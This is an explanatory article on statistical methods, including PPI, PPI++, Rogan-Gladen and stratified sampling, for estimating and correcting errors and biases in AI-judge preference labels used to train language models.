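# Correcting AI-judge preference labels with a small set of human-verified comparisons

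## How AI judges label training data, and what their mistakes do

A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers use these labels late in a language model's training, after it has learned to predict text and imitate good example answers. The labels can come from people, but they often come from another language model, called the AI judge. The judge is fast and cheap, but some of its labels are wrong. Developers can try to correct for these errors with several statistical methods that use a small verified set, which is a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons that have both the judge's label and a label checked by people. They use this set to measure how the judge errs and try to keep the errors out of the trained model.

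### Learning from comparisons

Each data point is a comparison, which consists of a prompt and two candidate answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the example of a user who asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political offices change hands, and the user prefers this second answer. The main reason to collect comparisons is that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

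To learn from the choices, a developer needs an assumption about how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every reward leaves the differences the same, so comparisons can show only the answers' relative rewards.

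A reward model is a language model whose text output developers have replaced with a single number, its estimate of r. Write y_w for the answer that the label marks as better and y_l for the other. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average, over all comparisons, of

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A wrong label is worse than a missing one. Suppose the reward model scores the better answer 2 points higher. A correct label then adds 0.13 to the loss, while a reversed label adds 2.13. The reversed label also produces a gradient about seven times as large, because the gradient grows as the probability the model assigns to the label falls.

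The developer then trains the policy, the model that will answer users, to produce answers with high reward. A penalty of strength β keeps it close to a reference model π_ref, normally the same model before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the best policy under this penalty has a known form,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

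where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference, and what remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The policy's own log-ratio now stands where the reward stood. Everything below about wrong labels therefore holds for reward models and for DPO alike.

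### Why the labels come from a model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe a typical labelling procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave their judge, Google's PaLM 2, instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, and had it write out its reasoning before answering "1" or "2". They used the probabilities of the two answers as the label, averaged over both orders of the summaries. They estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67 at 2023 prices. The AI labels did not visibly reduce quality. Human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the model it started from in 71% of summaries, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels.

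AI labels have become much cheaper since. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgments for five language-model judges from 2026. If the price of human labels hasn't changed, the money for 1,000 of them now buys between 90,000 and two million AI labels. The ratio is rough because the tasks differ in length, but it explains why a developer would use an AI judge to label most of a large dataset.

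In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 comparisons from LMArena, a platform where people vote between two models' answers. They left out ties. The judge's choice matched the human vote in 68.34% of cases. The answers come from older models, so the figure may not hold for answers from current ones.

The 68.34% agreement between the judge and single Arena votes reflects errors on both sides. If every vote were correct, the judge's flip rate, the probability that its label is the reverse of the human-verified one, would be almost 32%. But *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites an estimate that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark were wrong. If a fifth of the Arena votes were wrong, independently of the judge's errors, a flip rate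 of about 19% would produce the same agreement. Separating the judge's errors from the voters' takes a carefully drawn verified set.

### Random and systematic error

Two judges with the same flip rate can do very different damage, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. Random errors are equally likely whatever the content of the comparison, while systematic errors depend on some feature of it, such as the length of the answers.

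Take random error first. Let p be the probability that people choose answer A over answer B, and let the judge reverse each label with probability ε. The judge's labels then favour A with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is the same as p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The distance between each preference probability and one half shrinks by the same factor. The preferred answer stays the same as long as ε is below one half.

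A judge that favors longer answers might reverse 40% of the labels where people chose the shorter answer and none where they chose the longer one. If people choose the shorter answer half of the time, this judge's overall flip rate is 20%. The table compares it with a judge that reverses 20% of all labels at random, on comparisons between a short answer and a long one.

| True standing of the short answer | People choose it | Labels favour it, random flips | Labels favour it, taste for length |
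|---|---|---|---|
| ahead by 2 | 88% | 73% | 53% |
| ahead by 1 | 73% | 64% | 44% |
| level | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| behind by 1 | 27% | 36% | 16% |

In the second row, the short answer still leads after random flips, but the judge's bias towards length puts it behind. This bias does the same to every short answer whose true lead is below about 1.6. A reward model fitted to the last column learns to favor length, and more labels from that judge won't correct it. More labels can, however, compensate for random error. At a flip rate of 20%, the lean towards the better answer shrinks to 60% of its original size, so estimating it with the same precision takes roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels.

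Random flips distort the size of the fitted rewards when three or more answers are compared, even where the order of the rewards is right. The flips pull the preference probabilities toward one half, and the resulting probabilities no longer fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. This matters for a policy because training weighs reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

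In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that label noise in preference data typically varies with the input, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. They write the probability of an error as ρ(x) and show that the expected loss on each input is a weighted average of the loss under the true label, with weight 1 − ρ(x), and the loss under a wrong one, with weight ρ(x). Where ρ(x) is high, training mostly fits the wrong label. They also ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 6.09% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which come from a language model, and 47.77% in SHP, which come from people. These figures need caution because a tool that flags labels out of line with the rest of the data will probably miss a consistent preference for longer responses, which is part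 of the pattern.

### Known biases of AI judges

Position bias, the tendency to choose an answer for its place in the prompt, used to be severe. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model picked the same position again in 56% of cases, and the largest in 18%. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts change when the order is swapped than when the same prompt is sent again. The difference was 37 and 21 per 100 verdicts for two judges of the 2024 generation, and at most 6 for the five from 2026. It was still as high as 24 for typed decision models, a new and very cheap kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes the effect, so position bias now depends mainly on whether the developer pays for the second call.

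Length bias is harder to handle because judges disagree about its direction. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. It scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer at −0.12. In the later tests by Lukassen and colleagues, padding the better answer made all five 2026 judges choose the other one often enough to count as a bias. A correction that assumed judges prefer long answers would push some of these labels the wrong way. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also reports different preferences among four judges, one of which lacked the length bias of the other three, and warns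 that a judge's rate of agreement with people can hide such differences.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, eight judges ranked the answers of eight models. Each judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, and this held even for judges whose answers ranked among the weakest. Neither answer quality nor knowledge of which model wrote each answer explained the gap. This is a worry for training when a judge compares an answer from its own model with one from another model, because the label then partly reflects an answer's resemblance to the judge's own outputs.

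These three are the best known, but they may not be the largest. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly favoured answers with markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) over the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators chose the formatted version in only 57% of the 30 pairs they looked at, so these annotators shared little of the judges' preference. Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional tone also swayed judges of every generation they tested, although the rewriting that added the tone may also have changed the clarity of the answers.

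Adding a second judge may do little to cancel such errors. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and language-model judges tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompt effects. They note that either these items are hard for any model or the rewrites changed more than they should have, and that only human judgments of the same items could show which.

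### What wrong labels do to the trained model

Gao and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of label noise's effects on language models in 2024. They trained a 770-million-parameter policy with DPO on summaries and dialogue. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, which let them flip a chosen share of the labels. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the trained policy's answers beat those it gave before DPO training. Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The factor 1 − 2ε makes this steeper decline plausible, because the remaining signal falls by a fifth (from 1 to 0.8) between 0 and 10% noise, but by half (from 0.4 to 0.2) between 30 and 40%.

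They also concluded that the outcome depends on the rate of noise, not its type. This held for the three types they tested: uniform flips, flips concentrated on close comparisons, and flips from a reward model with Gaussian errors. None of these was biased toward a surface feature such as length.

Later work filled that gap, and on random error it agrees with the older result. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench, close to its score without noise, while one trained only on random labels scored 0.532, about chance. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random flips with length-dependent flips that made the labels favor shorter answers. At length-dependent flip rates of 20% and above, a model trained with a loss designed to withstand noisy labels was less accurate at identifying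 the better answer in test comparisons than one trained with DPO without such protection. The model was small (2.8 billion parameters) and the artificial bias was cruder than any real judge's, so the result may not carry over to larger models and real judges.

### Three plain uses of the data

A developer with a small verified set and a large AI-labelled pool (comparisons labelled only by the judge) can train on them in three ways without correcting any labels.

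One option is to use the human labels alone. They don't carry the AI judge's biases, and when there are plenty of them, they produce a better reward model. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on human labels predicted new human choices in summarization with 79.3% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for those trained on AI labels. In helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. But these datasets held tens of thousands of human labels. A few hundred are enough to estimate a single number, such as a flip rate, but not to teach a model what people want across every kind of prompt.

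Another option is to ignore the verified set and train on the AI labels alone. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on human labels and on AI labels performed nearly equally well, so this option is stronger than it sounds, at least where the judge's errors are mostly random.

The third option is to combine both sets of labels and treat them all as equally reliable. With 1,000 verified comparisons, 100,000 AI-labelled ones and a judge that errs in 20% of cases, this reduces the share of wrong labels only from 20% to 19.8%, and any bias the judge has toward longer responses remains almost as strong in the data. Lee and colleagues mixed AI labels with far more human labels than this and found no improvement. The policy trained on the mixture beat its starting point 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.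 A correction method is worth the effort only if it beats the best of these three options on the same data.

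## Drawing the verified set and estimating the flip rate

To estimate the judge's flip rate, the developer has people label a sample of the training comparisons without seeing the judge's verdicts, then counts how often the two sets of labels disagree. Most of the mistakes that can spoil the estimate happen while drawing or labeling the sample.

### From the pool to a count of disagreements

A random number generator should pick the sample from the AI-labelled pool itself, so that every comparison has the same chance of selection. An old benchmark is a poor substitute because a judge's accuracy can vary with the kind of answer. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 choose between answers from Claude Opus 4 and answers from other models. When the other model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge agreed with people in 82% of the cases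 where they preferred Claude's answer and 64% of the cases where they preferred Gemini's. With Qwen3-235B, the corresponding figures were 64% and 50%. Each figure is based on 20 to 30 human votes, so part of the drop may be chance.

The checkers should see the prompt and the two answers in random order, but not the judge's verdict, because a checker who sees it may accept it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) simulates this behaviour with checkers who record the AI's label whenever they overlook an AI error. If real checkers did the same and caught 70% of the errors, they would measure a true flip rate of 22% as 15.4%.

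People make mistakes even when they can't see the judge's verdict. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, removed the judge's scores from 80 conversations with an automated ordering agent and had two people mark defects independently. The two agreed on 72 conversations, or 90%. But defects were rare, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, was 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had found a real defect that the other had missed.

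As with the Arena votes, the checkers' own mistakes inflate the measured flip rate. If 5% of their labels are wrong at random, 22% disagreement means a true rate of about 19%. Mistakes that the checkers and the judge share lower the measured rate, since they look like agreement. A developer can reduce random mistakes by collecting two labels for each comparison and having a third person settle disagreements. Shared mistakes are harder to fix, and adding more checkers of the same kind won't help.

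The developer also needs a rule for ties before labelling begins. On Arena, voters call about a quarter of comparisons ties. If the developer drops ties from the verified set but the judge still has to pick a winner for similar comparisons in the pool, the measured flip rate covers only comparisons where people had a clear preference.

### The running example and its margin of error

Suppose that a developer has a pool of 100,000 AI-labelled comparisons and has people check 600 of them. They disagree with the judge on 132. The estimated flip rate is 132/600, or 22%, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

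ε̂ ± 1.96 · √(ε̂(1 − ε̂) / m)

where ε̂ is the estimated flip rate and m is the number of verified comparisons. This gives 22%, give or take 3.3 percentage points. The table shows the interval for other sample sizes with the same share of disagreements.

| Verified comparisons | Disagreements | Margin | 95% interval for the flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | ±8.1 points | 13.9% to 30.1% |
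| 600 | 132 | ±3.3 points | 18.7% to 25.3% |
| 2,000 | 440 | ±1.8 points | 20.2% to 23.8% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many human checks. The size of the pool hardly affects the margin, so 600 checks would give almost the same margin for a pool of ten million.

The precision the developer needs depends on how they will use the estimated flip rate, ε. Random flips multiply the training signal by 1 − 2ε, and some corrections divide by this factor to compensate. With 100 verified comparisons, the factor could be between 0.40 and 0.72, so the correction could be far too strong or too weak. With 2,000, the range narrows to 0.52 to 0.60.

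The simple formula breaks down when the counts are very small. Zhang and colleagues report a quality gate that caught none of 23 confirmed defects. The formula would put its detection rate at 0% with no margin of error. They instead used the Wilson interval, which still works near 0% and 100% and here runs from 0% to 14.3%. For 22 disagreements in 100, the Wilson interval is 15.0% to 31.1%, about a percentage point higher than the interval in the table.

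### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The flip rate measures how often the judge is wrong, but not in which direction. Suppose that each comparison in the pool sets an answer from a newer model against one from an older model, and the developer wants to know how often people would prefer the newer one. The judge picks it in 63% of the 99,400 unchecked comparisons. The verified set splits as follows:

| | Judge picks newer | Judge picks older | Total |
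|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer newer | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| People prefer older | 102 | 198 | 300 |

The judge recognises a win for the newer model in 270 of 300 cases, so its sensitivity q₁ is 0.90. It recognises a win for the older one in 198 of 300 cases, so its specificity q₀ is 0.66. Write θ for the true share of comparisons in which people prefer the newer answer. The judge picks the newer answer either because it is right about a win or because it is wrong about a loss, so the share it reports is

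p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the numbers above, θ is 0.29/0.56, or 51.8%. The judge's preference for the newer model was mostly error.

The estimator can become unstable when its denominator is close to zero. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge. It is zero for a judge that guesses, because q₀ + q₁ = 1 and the judge's reported share is then the same whatever people prefer. Between these two cases, dividing by the denominator magnifies any error in the numerator. A judge that is right 78% of the time on both kinds of comparison has a denominator of 0.56, which turns a one-point error in the numerator into 1.8 points. The same error becomes five points at 60% accuracy and ten at 55%. The denominator is itself estimated from the verified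 set, so it can be close to zero by chance.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case where the method failed outright. They studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, where an automatic gate passes or fails each conversation. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When p is zero, the numerator is q₀ − 1, which can't be positive. The estimated defect rate is therefore zero or below, however many defects there are, because the gate's labels carry no information about the true rate. The fault lay mostly in how the developers had connected the system. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use these notes and responded only to technical failures and hard-coded checks.

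### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over the unchecked pool and adds the average difference between the human and the judge's labels in the verified set:

θ = (judge's average in the pool) + (average of human label − judge's label in the verified set)

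In the example, people preferred the newer answer in 300 of 600 comparisons and the judge picked it in 372, an average difference of −0.12. Adding that difference to the judge's overall average of 0.63 gives an estimate of 51%. The formula never divides by a number that could be close to zero. If the judge never picks the newer answer, its average is zero and the estimate is the average of the human labels.

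Plain PPI has a weakness, which is that it relies fully on the judge's labels even when they are poor. A power-tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human average instead and adds a weighted adjustment:

θ = (human average) + λ · (judge's average in the pool − judge's average in the verified set)

The adjustment corrects for luck in the draw. In the example, the judge picked the newer answer in 62% of the verified comparisons and 63% of the others, which suggests that the verified set slightly underrepresents comparisons where the newer answer is better. With λ = 1 the formula is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The most precise choice, for n unchecked and m verified comparisons, is

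λ = n/(n + m) · Cov(human label, judge's label) / Var(judge's label)

This is close to zero for a judge whose labels are unrelated to people's. Here it is 0.59, and the estimate is 50.6%.

| Method | Share preferring the newer answer | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 63.0% | ±0.3 points, ignoring bias |
| 600 human labels alone | 50.0% | ±4.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 51.8% | ±5.6 points |
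| PPI | 51.0% | ±3.6 points |
| PPI++ | 50.6% | ±3.3 points |

The judge's labels alone give the narrowest interval but by far the worst estimate. Rogan-Gladen removes the bias but does worse here than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does best, though its margin of error only matches what about 900 human labels would give on their own, and a larger pool would barely reduce it.

### Which estimator is more precise

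As in the example, PPI is generally more precise than Rogan-Gladen. Chen and colleagues proved that this holds in large samples for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect, provided that the verified set is drawn at random from the pool. They also showed that for two-way labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any regular method can be with the same labels. In their simulations of 2,000 items with 20 to 200 human labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

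Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on real votes from Arena, with between 414 and 494 comparisons for each pair of models and human votes for a tenth of them. The 90% intervals for a win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, whose intervals are useless because they cover most of the range from 0 to 1. They did not compare these methods with using the human votes alone. By the ordinary formula, those 41 to 49 votes would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, which is narrower than any of these. In large samples, PPI++ intervals are no wider than those from human labels alone, so the extra width here probably comes from having so few votes.

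In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derived the conditions under which Rogan-Gladen, given unlimited labels from the judge, beats the same number of human labels used alone. When people prefer each side equally often and the judge errs equally in both directions, the flip rate has to be below 14.6%. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) met the conditions, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Under the same symmetry, plain PPI beats human labels alone as long as the flip rate is below about 25%. A judge that disagrees with single Arena votes in almost a third of cases exceeds both limits.

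Rogan-Gladen has one advantage over PPI: it stays accurate on average when the verified set and the current pool have different win rates, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Suppose the verified set comes from an earlier batch in which people preferred the newer answer only 30% of the time, while in the current pool they prefer it 50% of the time. Rogan-Gladen still gives 50% on average, but PPI gives about 41%, because the average difference between human and judge labels depends on the mix of wins and losses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues showed this advantage in simulations and chose Rogan-Gladen for that reason.

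The advantage depends on error rates staying the same when the answers change, and GPT-5.2's uneven results against Gemini and Qwen give some reason to doubt that they do. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one set of measured error rates to several models can also bias the comparison between them if the judge treats the models differently. It reports that PPI++ deteriorates less than Rogan-Gladen as the judge gets worse. A developer who draws the verified set at random from the training pool has no shift to correct for, and so has little reason to prefer Rogan-Gladen.

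A third approach accepts a little bias to gain precision. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the verified set. On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. The improvement was small, and largest when human labels were scarce. If the range misses the true error rates, the estimate will have a bias that more data won't remove.

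### When some comparisons are more likely to be checked

Developers often want people to check more of the hard comparisons, where the judge is less reliable. The sample then no longer resembles the pool, so the raw share of disagreements overestimates the pool's flip rate.

Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are hard, with a flip rate of 42%, and the other 80,000 are easy, with a flip rate of 17%. The overall flip rate is still 22%. The developer has people check 300 of each kind, and they find 126 disagreements among the hard ones and 51 among the easy ones. That is 177 in 600, or 29.5%. To undo the distortion, the developer weights each checked comparison by the inverse of its chance of selection:

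flip rate = (1/N) · Σ dᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the size of the pool, πᵢ is the chance that comparison i was drawn for checking, and dᵢ is 1 if the labels disagree and 0 if they don't. The sum runs over the checked comparisons. Each checked hard comparison had a 300 in 20,000 chance of being drawn, so it stands for 66.7 comparisons in the pool. Each easy one stands for 266.7. The weighted total is 8,400 hard flips plus 13,600 easy flips, which is 22,000 in 100,000 comparisons, or 22%. Because the weights depend on the chances, the developer must record each chance at the time of the draw.

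Leaving out the weights can invalidate the result even when the labels are accurate. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, simulated a platform that ranks ten models and mostly compares the ones currently at the top. They built intervals that should contain the true difference between two models 90% of the time. For the pair with the lowest coverage, the intervals contained the true difference 40% of the time with unweighted human labels and 0% with ordinary PPI++. Weighting the human labels raised this to 88%. A weighted version that added the judge's labels also reached 88%, and it cut the squared error by 30 to 36% across four ways of choosing pairs. A reward model stood in for the human voters, so the size of the gain may differ with real people.

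### How much a better choice of comparisons gains

Weighting removes the bias from unequal sampling but doesn't guarantee a smaller margin. In the example with 300 checks of each kind, the margin is 3.6 points, wider than the 3.3 points from a plain random sample, because the developer checked too few of the easy comparisons, which make up most of the pool.

The best split, Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of checks proportional to its share of the pool times the standard deviation of the quantity measured there. For a flip rate ε, the standard deviation is √(ε(1 − ε)), or 0.49 for the hard comparisons and 0.38 for the easy ones. This puts 148 checks in the hard group and 452 in the easy one, compared with 120 and 480 for a split in proportion to size. Either split gives a margin of 3.2 points. Almost all of the small gain over a plain random sample comes from fixing the number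 of checks in each group.

Allocation helps much more if the judge is almost never wrong on a large part of the pool. If it erred on 2% of one half and 42% of the other, the best split of labels would cut the variance by about 40% compared with random choice. Published gains vary in the same way. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports up to 28% lower squared error than random choice when testing models. On one knowledge test, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random. Shen and colleagues divided items into three groups by the judge's confidence and gave more labels to the uncertain groups. This, together with their limits on the error rates, lowered the squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest rival method.

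*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain. It derives the best rule for choosing which comparisons people should label when the aim is to rank models. The rule favours comparisons that people disagree on, that strongly affect the ranking and that are cheap to label. In tests on synthetic data, the rule lowered the error of estimated win rates from 0.141 to 0.130 and that of Bradley-Terry scores from 2.97 to 2.86 (both multiplied by 100). The margins around these figures overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance.

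The gains can be larger when the question is narrow. Sargent and colleagues tested how often 10,000 simulated votes were enough to establish which of the ten models was best. Choosing pairs at random succeeded in 38% of trials, and concentrating on models that might still be the best succeeded in 52%. Adding the judge's labels raised this to 74%. Estimating one flip rate for the whole pool is a broader question, and sending doubtful comparisons to people to fix their labels is a different aim.

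Choosing comparisons by the judge's stated confidence can also make the estimated flip rate less precise. Suppose the judge is so sure about one comparison that it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. If that comparison is drawn anyway and the judge turns out to be wrong, it counts as 10,000 flips and raises the estimated flip rate by ten percentage points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) tested this kind of sampling on three text-labelling tasks with confidence scores from GPT-4o. Confidence-based sampling often produced wider intervals than random sampling, but a more cautious mixture of the two was essentially never worse than either.

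Mixing works because it gives every comparison a minimum chance of selection. If the developer chooses half of the 600 checks at random, that chance is at least 0.3%, and no single disagreement can move the estimate by more than a third of a percentage point. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a way to choose the rest. It starts with a batch drawn uniformly at random and trains a model on it to predict where the AI's labels are wrong. Later batches include more items with high predicted error, and the predictions improve after each batch. The final estimate uses inverse-probability weights.

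For a set of a few hundred comparisons, a simpler design gets most of the benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using the judge's scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding a correction or an adaptive scheme only if it improves the result enough to justify its full cost. In the running example, the developer would sort the pool by the judge's confidence, divide it into a few groups and draw from each in proportion to its size. Every comparison then has the same chance of selection, so the developer can estimate the flip rate without weights. To decide how many labels to buy, the developer can use the margin formula above or, to detect a difference of a given size, the sample-size formulas in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026).

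## Telling random judge errors from systematic ones

A flip rate of 22% can come from a judge that errs at random or from one with a strong bias. To find out which, the developer can split the verified comparisons into groups and estimate a flip rate for each. This takes no new human labels, but each estimate is less precise because it uses fewer comparisons.

### Splitting the errors by length

Suppose that in 400 of the 600 verified comparisons, one answer is much longer than the other. These comparisons contain 120 of the 132 errors, a flip rate of 30%. The other 200 contain 12 errors, a rate of 6%. The judge errs more often when the lengths differ greatly, but this split doesn't show whether it favours longer or shorter answers. To find out, the developer has to split the 400 comparisons by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

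| Group | Comparisons | Errors | Flip rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar lengths | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Large gap, people prefer the longer answer | 240 | 12 | 5.0% | 2.9% to 8.5% |
| Large gap, people prefer the shorter answer | 160 | 108 | 67.5% | 59.9% to 74.3% |

When people prefer the much shorter answer, the judge is wrong two times out of three, which is worse than random guessing. If its errors were spread randomly across the large-gap comparisons, there would be about 72 in the second row and 48 in the third, instead of 12 and 108. The two flip rates differ by 62.5 percentage points, give or take 7.8, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

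The developer can't fix this by reversing the labels in the third row, because the AI-labelled pool records only the judge's choice, not which answer people prefer. In the 400 large-gap comparisons, the judge chose the longer answer 336 times and was wrong in 108 (32%). It chose the shorter answer 64 times and was wrong in 12 (19%). Both rates are below one half, so reversing all the labels of either kind would add more errors than it removed.

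Splitting disagreements by whether the human chose the shorter or longer answer can also mislead if each human label is a single vote. Suppose 60% of people would choose the longer answer in every comparison. A judge that always picks the majority's choice would disagree with every vote for the shorter answer and none for the longer one, so it would look extremely biased even though it always picked the answer most people prefer. Collecting several votes on some of the comparisons shows whether people agree that the shorter answer is better.

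### Author model, answer order and topic

The same 132 errors are also related to which model wrote the answer people preferred. In the earlier table, the judge erred in 10% of the comparisons where people preferred the newer model's answer and in 34% of those where they preferred the older model's. If the newer model tends to write longer answers, a bias towards length could explain this difference. The developer can check this by looking at the comparisons where the newer model wrote the shorter answer. If the judge favours the older model there, length is a better explanation than a bias towards the newer model.

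An overall agreement rate can hide a judge's strong preference for one kind of author. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. People preferred the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of cases, while the judge preferred it in 98.3%. The judge's average agreement with people was still 64.9%, not far below GPT-5.2's 68% on Arena, where nothing suggests the judge was so one-sided.

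The effect of answer order is easier to test because the developer can show the judge each pair in both orders and needs no human labels. This bias matters most in close comparisons, and its measured size depends on the set-up. Soumik measured position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, far less than their formatting bias. But Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found large effects in judges that had to answer with a single letter. They estimated that, given two equally good answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose the first about 80% of the time and DeepSeek-chat would choose the second about 92% of the time.

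Systematic differences between AI judges and people can also depend on topic. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six judges with Arena voters and found significant differences in their preferences across all prompts, but no significant ones on technical prompts alone. The technical subset had fewer comparisons, so the analysis may have missed smaller differences.

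### Many features and few labels

The more groups a developer checks, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. If the 600 comparisons cover ten topics equally, each topic has 60, and a flip rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Even if the true rate were the same in all ten topics, the measured rates would typically range from about 14% to 30%. With 20 independent features, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

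A simple precaution is to choose a few features before looking at the errors and divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The length result in the example would meet this stricter threshold even with hundreds of tests, but a weak effect of topic probably wouldn't.

Regression can test several features together. Maia Polo and colleagues predicted the human verdict from the judge's score and the differences between the two answers in length, formatting, tone and other features. They started with 47 features, merged those that were closely correlated and adjusted the tests to limit false discoveries. On almost 5,000 Arena comparisons, all six judges favored bold text more than people did and long answers less. The judge in the running example has the opposite length bias.

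Searching dozens of features in this way takes more labels than a small verified set provides. When Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the Arena analysis with a tenth of the data (450 to 500 comparisons), they found only 8% of the original differences, and only a third of the differences they flagged matched the full analysis. With half of the data, they found 46% of the original differences, and 61% of those they flagged matched. They did not adjust for multiple tests in these repeats, which made false alarms more likely. Six hundred comparisons are still enough to confirm a large bias that the developer already suspects.

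### Separating bias from real preference

People may like long answers too. In the running example, they chose the longer answer in 240 of the 400 large-gap comparisons, or 60%, while the judge chose it in 84%, so only the 24-point difference is bias. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore argue that corrections should aim for human preferences rather than neutrality. If the developer forced the judge's labels to favour long and short answers equally, the labels would undervalue long answers compared with people.

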